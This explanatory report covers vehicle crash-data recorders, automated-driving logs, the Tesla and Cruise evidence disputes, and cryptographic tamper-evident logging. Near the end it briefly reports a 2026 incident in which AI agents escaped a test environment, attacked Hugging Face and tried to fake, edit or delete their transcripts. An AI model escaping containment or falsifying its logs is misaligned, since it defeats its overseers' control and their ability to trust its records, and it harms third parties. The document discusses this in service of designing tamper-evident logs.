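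An owner has to decide whether to turn off an EDR before she knows what it will record. After a crash, she may know whether the data will hurt her. Owners who could delete records could therefore erase the incriminating ones and keep the helpful ones, while an off switch would prevent both kinds from being recorded.

An owner who turns off her car's EDR to protect her privacy could also lose evidence that the car was at fault in a crash. In September 2008, two teenagers died in a Chevrolet Cobalt crash in Michigan. The car's EDR showed that the ignition switch had slipped out of the "run" position, which turned off the engine and disabled the air bags. The Congressional Research Service reports that EDR data from several such crashes contributed directly to General Motors' decision to recall 2.6 million vehicles.

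But the bill's supporters were responding to a real imbalance between carmakers and buyers. The federal standard applies only to cars that have an EDR, and the carmaker decides whether to install one. NHTSA proposed making EDRs compulsory in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. A buyer who doesn't want an EDR therefore has almost no new cars to choose from.

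### From 5 seconds to 20

NHTSA's December 2024 rule greatly increases how much data an EDR must record before a crash. The increase applies to speed, throttle and braking. It also applies to four other measurements, including steering, if the recorder stores them.

| | Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
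| Samples of each measurement, including the one at the start | 11 | 201 |
| Road covered at 100 km/h | 139 metres | 556 metres |
| Distance between samples at 100 km/h | 14 metres | 2.8 metres |

Recording for four times as long at five times the rate gives about 20 times as many samples, or slightly over 18 times counting the extra sample at the start. NHTSA puts the additional memory at 2,660 bytes for all seven measurements in two crashes, which is tiny by modern standards.

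The case for 20 seconds comes from a study that Virginia Tech did for NHTSA. Researchers first examined existing EDR records and found that 5-second recordings often missed the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash. In 88 percent of the crashes in which a car left the road, the driver had started steering before the recording began. The researchers then measured how long drivers' manoeuvres took, using data from instrumented cars in ordinary traffic. Approaching and crossing an intersection typically took 12.6 to 15.1 seconds, depending on the number of lanes. A 20-second recording could therefore show whether a driver slowed for a stop sign, if an investigator knew where the sign was.

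The result depends heavily on intersections. Without them, 12.3 seconds would have covered 90 percent of the manoeuvres in the study. General Motors told NHTSA that 8 seconds was more than enough. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators, argued that a 20-second recording would capture a lot of driving unrelated to the cause of the crash. NHTSA answered the privacy concern by noting that EDRs don't record anyone's identity, that they overwrite ordinary driving, and that the Driver Privacy Act limits access. These protections don't help an owner who wants to remove the first 15 seconds of a crash record.

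Carmakers had more success arguing against the September 2027 deadline. Auto Innovators said that meeting it would require expensive redesigns and that some manufacturers might turn their EDRs off instead. Parts suppliers warned that writing more data after a crash could require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and possibly new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. It also noted that nearly 41,000 people had died on US roads in 2023.

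In May 2026 NHTSA sided with the carmakers and delayed the new requirement. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars must meet it from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

In 2024 NHTSA found no compelling reason for a phase-in and wrote that it didn't share the concern about manufacturers turning off their recorders, but in 2026 it gave that risk as a reason for the delay. The threat was credible because the standard lets a manufacturer sell cars without a working EDR. NHTSA estimated that the upgrade costs only $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder, so most manufacturers would probably have complied eventually, but the agency didn't want to lose all the data from the cars of those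 that didn't.

### A lock against other people

The group from the engineering body IEEE that warned NHTSA about outsiders deleting data through a car's diagnostic port also proposed a way to prevent it. Its standard, IEEE 1616.1, includes a "forensic gate" that would use encrypted digital keys to protect the EDR from tampering, while still giving access to the owner and anyone with a legal exception under the Driver Privacy Act. The group wanted NHTSA to make the standard compulsory and keep the 2027 deadline.

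NHTSA declined, saying that the standard was outside the scope of a rule about deadlines and that adopting it would require a new round of public comment. It added that IEEE 1616.1 mainly concerns a different device, which records whether a human or the automated system was driving. NHTSA doesn't address the warning about deletion elsewhere in the rule. In its reply on privacy, it again cites the Driver Privacy Act, which restricts who may access the data but doesn't cover what they may do to it. An outsider who accessed a recorder without permission and wiped it would presumably violate the Act, but nothing in the Act would help anyone recover the data.

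The danger is hard to gauge. NHTSA's summary of the group's comment mentions no case in which an outsider deleted crash data this way, and the group was promoting its own standard. But someone who faces a claim after a crash may want to delete the data, and the car may spend weeks in a tow yard or repair shop, where that person could get to the port more easily than the owner.

A gate would also raise the question of who holds the key. An earlier IEEE standard, from 2010, would have given the motorist a key that locked the diagnostic port. That would protect her data from strangers, but it wouldn't protect the record from her, since she could open the lock herself. A gate could protect the record from everyone only if its keys let people read the data but not delete it. Such keys would be compatible with the owner's rights under the Driver Privacy Act, since the rights it spells out all concern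 access.

### The compulsory recorder in Europe

US law lets carmakers choose whether to install an EDR, but the European Union (2019) made one compulsory in Regulation 2019/2144, which also requires that nobody be able to deactivate it. The requirement has applied to new types of cars and vans since July 2022 and to all new ones since July 2024. According to the EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe*, new types of trucks and buses have had to comply since January 2026, and all newly registered ones must comply from January 2029.

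The Regulation compensates for this by limiting what the record can reveal about a person. The data must be anonymised, and the recorder must not store anything that would identify the individual car or its owner. The technical rules for cars and vans, also published by the European Union, exclude from the record the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash.

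This anonymity works well in a research database of ten thousand crashes but less well at the scene, where an investigator who takes the recorder out of a wreck knows whose car it was. The missing date may also make it harder to prove that a stored record belongs to the crash in dispute, particularly if the car has been in more than one. The US standard doesn't require a date either, but it does require a count of how many times the car had been started, recorded at the crash and again at the download. If the two counts are nearly the same, the crash was probably recent.

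The Regulation also requires protection against "manipulation and misuse". A recorder that the owner could wipe after a crash would hardly satisfy that requirement, although the Regulation doesn't mention erasure by the owner. A European owner therefore can't stop the recording and probably can't lawfully buy a new car that lets her delete it. But the record doesn't contain her name, her route or the time of day.

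## Holding a record: automated driving data kept by the manufacturer

A car's event data recorder (EDR) keeps its data in the car, but cars that can steer themselves may also send data to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then holds the uploaded copy and can delete it, while the car's owner or a pedestrian injured by the car cannot. If somebody sues over a crash, the manufacturer may be both the defendant and the keeper of the best evidence.

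### What stays in the car and what leaves it

A self-driving car produces more data than a manufacturer would want to store. Alhabib and Yadav put the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, at 10 to 70 megabytes a second. Adding the cameras' 20 to 40 megabytes a second brings the total to between 108 and 396 gigabytes an hour. Manufacturers therefore have to choose what the car saves and uploads, and a crash is an obvious time to save more.

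Tesla's method became public through a lawsuit. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car's computer gathers the relevant data into a single package, which Tesla calls a snapshot, then compresses it and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's servers unpack the snapshot, distribute the files and index them. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video" showing what the car's software was detecting and planning before the crash, which an EDR does not record.

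| Record | Where it is | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR crash record | In the car | Anyone with the download tool and a legal right to use it | Probably nobody without special equipment, once an air bag has fired |
| Log of who was driving, where the law requires one | In the car | Anyone with a legal right to it, through the diagnostic port | Nobody, if the protection works, though the oldest entries make way for new ones |
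| Snapshot, copy in the car | In the car's Autopilot computer | Tesla, or a specialist who has the hardware | The car's own software, automatically |
| Snapshot, uploaded copy | On Tesla's servers | Tesla | Tesla |

The owner's rights under the Driver Privacy Act probably don't extend to a snapshot, because the Act covers only EDR data, which by definition excludes video.

### A log of who was driving

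When software can drive a car and then hand control back, crash investigators need to know whether the person or the software was driving at the time. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems control steering and speed for long periods without further commands from the driver, and work only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. Chapter 8 requires every car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records who was driving.

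The DSSAD records each time the lane keeping system switches on or off. If the driver ended the automated driving, it also records how, such as by pressing a button or turning the steering wheel. It logs each "transition demand", a request that the driver take over, along with the reason, such as a fault, an unbuckled driver's seat belt, or a planned event like the end of the motorway. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures, and the "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the car stops itself if nobody responds.

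Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and the software version in use must be identifiable. Suppose the log shows that the system switched on at 14:02:10, issued a transition demand at 14:31:05 and detected a collision at 14:31:09. The driver had about four seconds' notice (between two and six, since each time may be out by a second). Under the Regulation, the car must wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, so this driver would have a good argument that she had no fair chance to take over.

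Unlike an EDR, a DSSAD covers months of driving and stores no speed data. European rules keep the date and time out of the EDR to protect the driver's anonymity, but the DSSAD must log when the EDR was triggered, so an investigator who reads both can recover the date.

The Regulation sets no fixed capacity for the DSSAD but requires the manufacturer to document it. A footnote equates 2,500 timestamps with about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. A commuter whose car made 50 entries a day would fill a memory of that size in 50 days. When full, the DSSAD overwrites its oldest entries first, and it has no event lock like the EDR's. The data must survive a severe crash and remain retrievable if the car loses its main power supply.

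The Regulation also requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as data erasure. It makes no exception for the owner, so an erase button like the one pilots have would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The Regulation doesn't specify how to protect the log from the manufacturer, which designs the protection and writes the car's software.

A UN working group said the DSSAD is meant to monitor the safety of automated driving and identify when the system was in control, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The group accepted settling liability as a secondary use of the data, though that may be what interests courts most.

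The newer UN rules expand what a DSSAD records. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which advises the British government on a wider UN regulation for automated driving systems, describes a next DSSAD that also stores a time series of measurements after a trigger, making it more like an EDR. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* (May 2026) puts the guidance on DSSADs in an annex of that regulation and general requirements in its main text.

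### Who must hold the log, and for how long

Regulation 157 leaves access and availability to national law. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), OICA, the carmakers' international association, complained that the Regulation had no common rules on availability, access and retrieval, and that some countries wanted extra data such as the car's location.

In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with a highly or fully automated driving function to store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. Traffic authorities may demand the data. After an accident, the car's keeper (the person who runs it, who may not be its owner) must ensure that people with a legal claim get the data they need. The section requires the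 data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

For cars that need no driver, German law (section 1g) requires the keeper to store the data. It also requires the manufacturer to build the car so that the keeper can do this, since a duty to keep records is useless if someone else controls the storage. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may demand the data.

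Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on the company behind the technology. Each self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, which answers for how the car drives. The Act leaves most details of data collection and sharing to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended keeping the data for 39 months, slightly longer than the three years an injured person usually has to sue. For lane keeping systems, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks the manufacturer to explain how to download the DSSAD data and how long cars in the UK keep it.

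China has a mandatory national standard for DSSADs, GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new types of car since January 2026. Shenzhen has had its own rules since 2022, which require a car to record at least the last 90 seconds before an accident or malfunction, including video from inside and outside, and keep the data for at least 30 days. Traffic police may use the data to assign fault once they have verified it. If the data is kept for only 30 days, it may be deleted while an injured person is still in hospital and hasn't yet found a lawyer.

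### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes how he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured. Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road, so the car wouldn't have needed a DSSAD even under Regulation 157. The snapshot was the best record of what the software had detected.

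According to court records described in Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot immediately after the crash and Tesla's servers sent back a confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which was standard practice according to testimony. Unlinking leaves the data in place until something overwrites it, as does the erase button on some cockpit voice recorders.

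About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot computer and media unit to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. Riso testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted, then handed back the thumb drive. The technician said under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that account and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have put the snapshot at risk.

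Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. In May 2023 they asked for the crash data. Tesla says it found video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the car's Autopilot computer number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. This was a weak inference, because the index would look the same if the snapshot had arrived and someone had later misfiled it or deleted its entry.

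In August 2024 the plaintiffs got both units back from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data off damaged Teslas. He says Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, and that he objected because this could destroy the evidence. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found the snapshot, still marked for deletion, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

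### Allegation, testimony and finding

The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up: that somebody at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that Tesla had talked the police investigator out of asking for it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the court to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective.

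The testimony about the servers was less definite. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. In Law360's account of the trial, David Shoemaker, who manages the team, said that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, and that he didn't know how or why. Both accounts could be true, since a person can delete a file deliberately without realising what it is. A deletion is harder to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data throughout. Perhaps the index entries disappeared and the files stayed, but no one has established that.

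Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the allegations in April 2025, three months before the trial. She was "not persuaded" that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy evidence. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" to find and produce evidence it had possessed since the start of the lawsuit, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot. To end the case, she would have had to find both bad faith and real harm to the plaintiffs' case, and she found neither.

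Her finding on harm depended on luck. The plaintiffs got the data in time because the police had stored the hardware for five years, nothing had overwritten the hidden copy, and an outsider knew how to read it. Most wrecks go to an insurer and then to a scrapyard. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to tell their insurer to hold the car until they know what happened.

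The confirmation that Tesla's server sent to the car was the best proof that the upload had arrived, but it was stored in a computer that the plaintiffs couldn't read for years. If the car had also sent an outside party a receipt with a cryptographic summary of the package, the plaintiffs could have shown from the beginning that the snapshot existed. They would still have needed a full copy outside Tesla's control to learn what the snapshot contained, and the Highway Patrol had one without knowing it.

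Such copies may be less useful in future. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter controls presumably make it harder for thieves and other snoopers to read a car's data, but they leave an injured person more dependent on the manufacturer.

### The verdict and the appeal

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while still planning a path through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, those distances leave roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs said that radar data in a separate log showed the SUV more than 350 feet away, nearly 4 seconds before impact. They argued that the car had failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he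 had been looking at the road, and its lawyer told the jury that the company would never have wanted to hide such helpful evidence.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, of which Tesla's share is $19.5 million. Tesla also owes Angulo $23.1 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs were willing to settle for $60 million before the trial, but Tesla refused.

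The lost snapshot may have influenced the jury more than the judge intended. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses testified about nothing else. By Tesla's account, after the jury had heard this evidence, Bloom ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages, but she declined to tell the jury so and let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted the plaintiffs' expert, who told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, the jury punished Tesla for something the judge had not found. But she was only guessing at the jury's reasons, and the jury had also heard a good deal about Autopilot's design and Tesla's marketing.

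Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. A coalition of business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla at the same time. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

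### Cruise: a complete record and an incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise had video of the whole event and never lost its data.

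Cruise met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department received a complete copy on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. It also concluded that the staff had chosen to rely on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it. The firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and didn't find that anyone had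 meant to deceive them. Cruise paid for the review, so its more favourable conclusions should be treated with some caution.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise complied with their terms for three years.

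A tamper-evident log would not have helped here, because nobody changed the record. A copy sent straight from the car to the regulator would have helped, if someone there had watched it to the end. But robotaxis film everyone they pass, so sending regulators all their footage would seriously invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with any crash. Sending only the minutes around a collision would avoid most of that.

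The alternative is to leave the record with the company and punish it for withholding anything important. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime for an authorised self-driving entity to give the government false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it must provide, with a more serious offence for cases involving death or serious injury. Such a law gives the company a strong reason to disclose everything it should. It does less when a company has honestly lost track of a file, as Judge Bloom found that Tesla had, and it depends on someone outside the company discovering that something is missing.

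## Tamper evidence: how a change to a log is made to show

Tesla's index couldn't show whether the missing snapshot had never arrived or someone had deleted its entry. Most logs have this weakness, because anyone who can write to one can usually change or remove an entry without leaving a trace. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, even to people who don't trust the log's custodian, but it can't prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

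### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a given SHA-256 hash, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a file can therefore tell later whether another file is identical to the original. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for preserving evidence about AI agents, notes that the US standards institute NIST still approves SHA-256.

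A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. She uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If someone changes the data, the old signature no longer matches.

Signatures don't protect a log from the person who holds the key, because that person can always sign a new version. Signing each entry separately doesn't protect the set of entries either. Mih (2026) observes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard, that if someone removes a signed record from a collection, every remaining signature will still be valid.

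### A chain of three entries

In the household example, an AI agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person. Suppose the woman who runs the agent had approved the wrong address, and the log has three entries:

- X1: At 09:14 the user asks the agent to send the file to her lawyer.
- X2: At 09:15 the user approves an address that isn't her lawyer's.
- X3: At 09:16 the agent sends the file.

A hash chain gives each entry a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash. In the formulas below, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and C0 is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros.

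```
C1 = H(C0 ‖ X1)
C2 = H(C1 ‖ X2)
C3 = H(C2 ‖ X3)
```

To check the log, a reader recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. If the woman rewrites X2 so that the agent appears to have picked the address without asking her, the check on entry 2 fails, because the new text doesn't produce the stored C2. She can replace C2 with a hash that fits, but then the check on entry 3 fails, because C3 was computed from the old C2. If she replaces C3 as well, the whole chain is valid again.

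| What she changes | Check on entry 2 | Check on entry 3 | Comparison with an outside copy of C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | Fails | Passes | Matches |
| X2 and C2 | Passes | Fails | Matches |
| X2, C2 and C3 | Passes | Passes | Doesn't match |

A program could recompute a much longer chain in moments. If the chain never leaves its owner's computer, an edit will therefore show only if the editor fails to recompute the chain. Someone else must already have the original C3 for a recomputed chain to be detected.

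### Checkpoints and missing endings

If the woman's computer had sent C3 to her lawyer at 09:17, he could have detected the edit. C3 would have been a checkpoint, a short summary of the log at one moment, held by an outside party. A checkpoint usually also contains the number of entries, the time and a signature that lets the recipient prove who issued it. It doesn't disclose the entries. In Mih's design, the log stays on its owner's machine, and the checkpoints reveal only how many entries it has and how often the owner issues them.

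The recipient can also be another machine. Schneier and Kelsey describe two machines that swap their latest chain values, each writing the other's value into its own log. They had electronic wallets in mind, but two AI agents that do business with each other could do the same. Each owner would then need the other's help to rewrite her log unnoticed.

Removing the newest entries is easier than changing an old one. If the woman deletes X3 and C3, she leaves a valid chain of two entries, since nothing in the first two depends on the third. A notebook with numbered pages has the same problem, because nobody notices that the last page is gone unless they know how many there were. To notice the loss, a reader needs a checkpoint that covers X3 or some other reason to expect three entries.

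Mih's draft deals with this by requiring the log's operator to declare a maximum time between checkpoints, so that a late checkpoint serves as a warning. It also forbids the operator from claiming this protection for entries newer than the last checkpoint that an outsider has confirmed. The example AI agent job in OpenAI's documentation produced about 780 model responses and tool calls an hour. With hourly checkpoints, someone who acted quickly after an accident could rewrite hundreds of entries, including the most important ones. Brömme's solution is to send out hashes of routine messages in batches, but to send hashes of important events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately.

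### Destroying yesterday's key

A machine may be out of contact for days and unable to send a checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey designed a method for this situation that gives the log forward security, which means that someone who takes over the machine today can't forge yesterday's entries. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody can make a valid tag without the key.

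The machine first shares a starting key, A0, with a trusted computer elsewhere. Then, for each entry, number j:

1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, which gives a new chain value, Yj.
2. It computes the tag Zj = MAC(Aj, Yj) and stores it with the entry.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, Aj+1 = H(Aj), and permanently erases Aj.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has written entry 500. He finds key A501 in its memory, but hashing works in only one direction, so he can't work back to A200. Without A200 he can't make a valid tag for a false entry 200. The trusted computer still has A0, so it can hash that key 200 times to get A200 and check the tag. The encryption keys also come from these secret keys, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

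The intruder can still delete earlier entries. But if he cuts the log back to entry 199, he can't write a valid entry 200 or the closing record that ends a finished log, because both require A200, which he doesn't have. When the machine next reports to the trusted computer, the computer will find that entries are missing, but it can't recover them. From entry 501 onwards, the intruder has the keys and can write whatever he likes, including false entries that show a normal day.

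Forward security protects the owner's log from a later intruder, but it does much less to protect other people from the owner. If she controls the machine from the start, she may be able to copy A0 before the machine erases it, and with A0 she can make every later key. To prevent this, the machine would have to keep its keys in hardware she can't read. Schneier and Kelsey's electronic wallet has such hardware, because the bank doesn't want the customer to rewrite the log.

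An AI agent may itself be the intruder. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and that there had been attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts. If the logging machine had used forward security, investigators could have detected edits to anything it had recorded before an agent took control of it. But the investigators reported some success in the agents' attempts to fake tool calls, and a false tool call that enters the log in the normal way gets a valid tag.

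A machine with a fast and reliable connection doesn't need this method, because it can send every entry to the trusted computer as it is written. Most AI agents are always online, so their harnesses could do that. But the trusted computer would then hold the user's private mail, which a checkpoint leaves on the original machine.

### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry in a hash chain is slow because a reader has to work through every entry between it and the latest checkpoint. In a chain of a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

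A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces the work. The program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until it has a single hash, the root. The root serves as the checkpoint. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give precise rules for building the tree and an example with seven entries, redrawn here with different labels:

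```
                 root
               /      \
             P          Q
           /   \       /  \
         A      B     C    h7
        / \    / \   / \
       h1 h2  h3 h4 h5 h6
```

Here h4 is the hash of entry 4, B = H(h3 ‖ h4), P = H(A ‖ B) and root = H(P ‖ Q). (The actual rules also add a 0 before each entry and a 1 before each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

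A membership proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 4, the log's operator supplies the entry and the hashes h3, A and Q. The reader hashes the entry to get h4, combines it with h3 to get B, combines B with A to get P, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 4 is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an outsider kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries and its root was P. To prove that the seven-entry log extends the older one, the operator supplies only Q, and the outsider checks that H(P ‖ Q) equals the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the new tree would contain a different value in place of P, and he could find no Q that passes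 this check.

Proofs stay short because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so a membership proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A proof for a log of a billion entries would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built and measured a log of this type. They collected four million events from 13 servers in their university department over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. A membership proof, which shows that an event is in the log, averaged about 3,100 bytes for a random event, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The proofs were larger than the minimum possible, partly because each node in the tree also carried data for searching the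 log.

Their program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core and spent 83 percent of its time computing signatures. It could have added 10,500 a second if the signing had been done elsewhere. It produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14 gigabytes of events. An AI agent's entries are usually longer than a server's, so the tree would be smaller relative to the log entries.

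At the pace of OpenAI's example job, a single core of a 2009 computer could have kept tamper-evident logs for about 8,000 agents. The computation required is therefore a poor excuse for not having them, but they remain rare. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, reviewed the documentation of eleven products that record AI agents' actions and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. The paper promotes an alternative to those products, but their makers could easily refute the claim if it were wrong.

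A tree also reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, he can tamper with the entries it covers. Not everyone has to check everything, because random checks make it very unlikely that an operator who tampers regularly will escape notice.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known large system built on Merkle trees deals with website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these, and any of them can issue one for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged a certificate for Google's sites, which they used to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran.

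A team at Google responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates. Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that runs some of the logs, reported that they had taken in more than 17 billion certificates. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise to include it. Chrome's policy requires the log's operator to do so within 24 hours. The major browsers reject certificates that don't come with enough of these promises. Other parties, called monitors, download every new entry, so a website's owner can find out if someone has obtained a certificate in the site's name. The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate in secret, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

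A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log. He could show the victim's browser a version with a forged certificate and the website's owner a version without it. Each version is a valid tree, so each observer's checks succeed.

The two observers can catch him by comparing their signed checkpoints. If both checkpoints list the same number of entries but have different roots, he has signed two contradictory statements and can't plausibly deny it. If the numbers differ, the observers can ask him for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which he can't produce. Engineers call this comparison "gossip". Laurie and colleagues leave open how it should work, and they warn that without it users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Google does some of the comparing itself. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy calls for tests that a log looks the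 same from every point of view before Chrome accepts it.

Newer systems give this job to witnesses, independent parties that each sign a log's checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are 15 witnesses, and users accept a checkpoint only if at least 8 have signed it. An operator with two conflicting versions would need 8 signatures on each, or 16 in all, so at least one witness would have to break this rule and sign both. If users require 10 signatures, at least five witnesses would have to do so.

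Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 such devices looked after by volunteers around the world. One team designed them all, so a design flaw could affect every device at once, and the network's developers want other organisations to run witnesses too. The devices don't check the contents of the entries, which is the monitors' job.

Running a log to this standard is hard. Cloudflare reports that a single flipped bit, from faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, has been enough to get a log disqualified. Accidental damage looks the same as an attack under the mathematical checks, and an operator can't quietly repair it because the system is designed to detect such changes. In April 2025 only six organisations ran these logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority,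 would shut down its older logs completely in February 2026 and keep only those with a newer design. Tamper evidence doesn't prevent an operator from shutting down a log, so people who want the old entries need their own copies.

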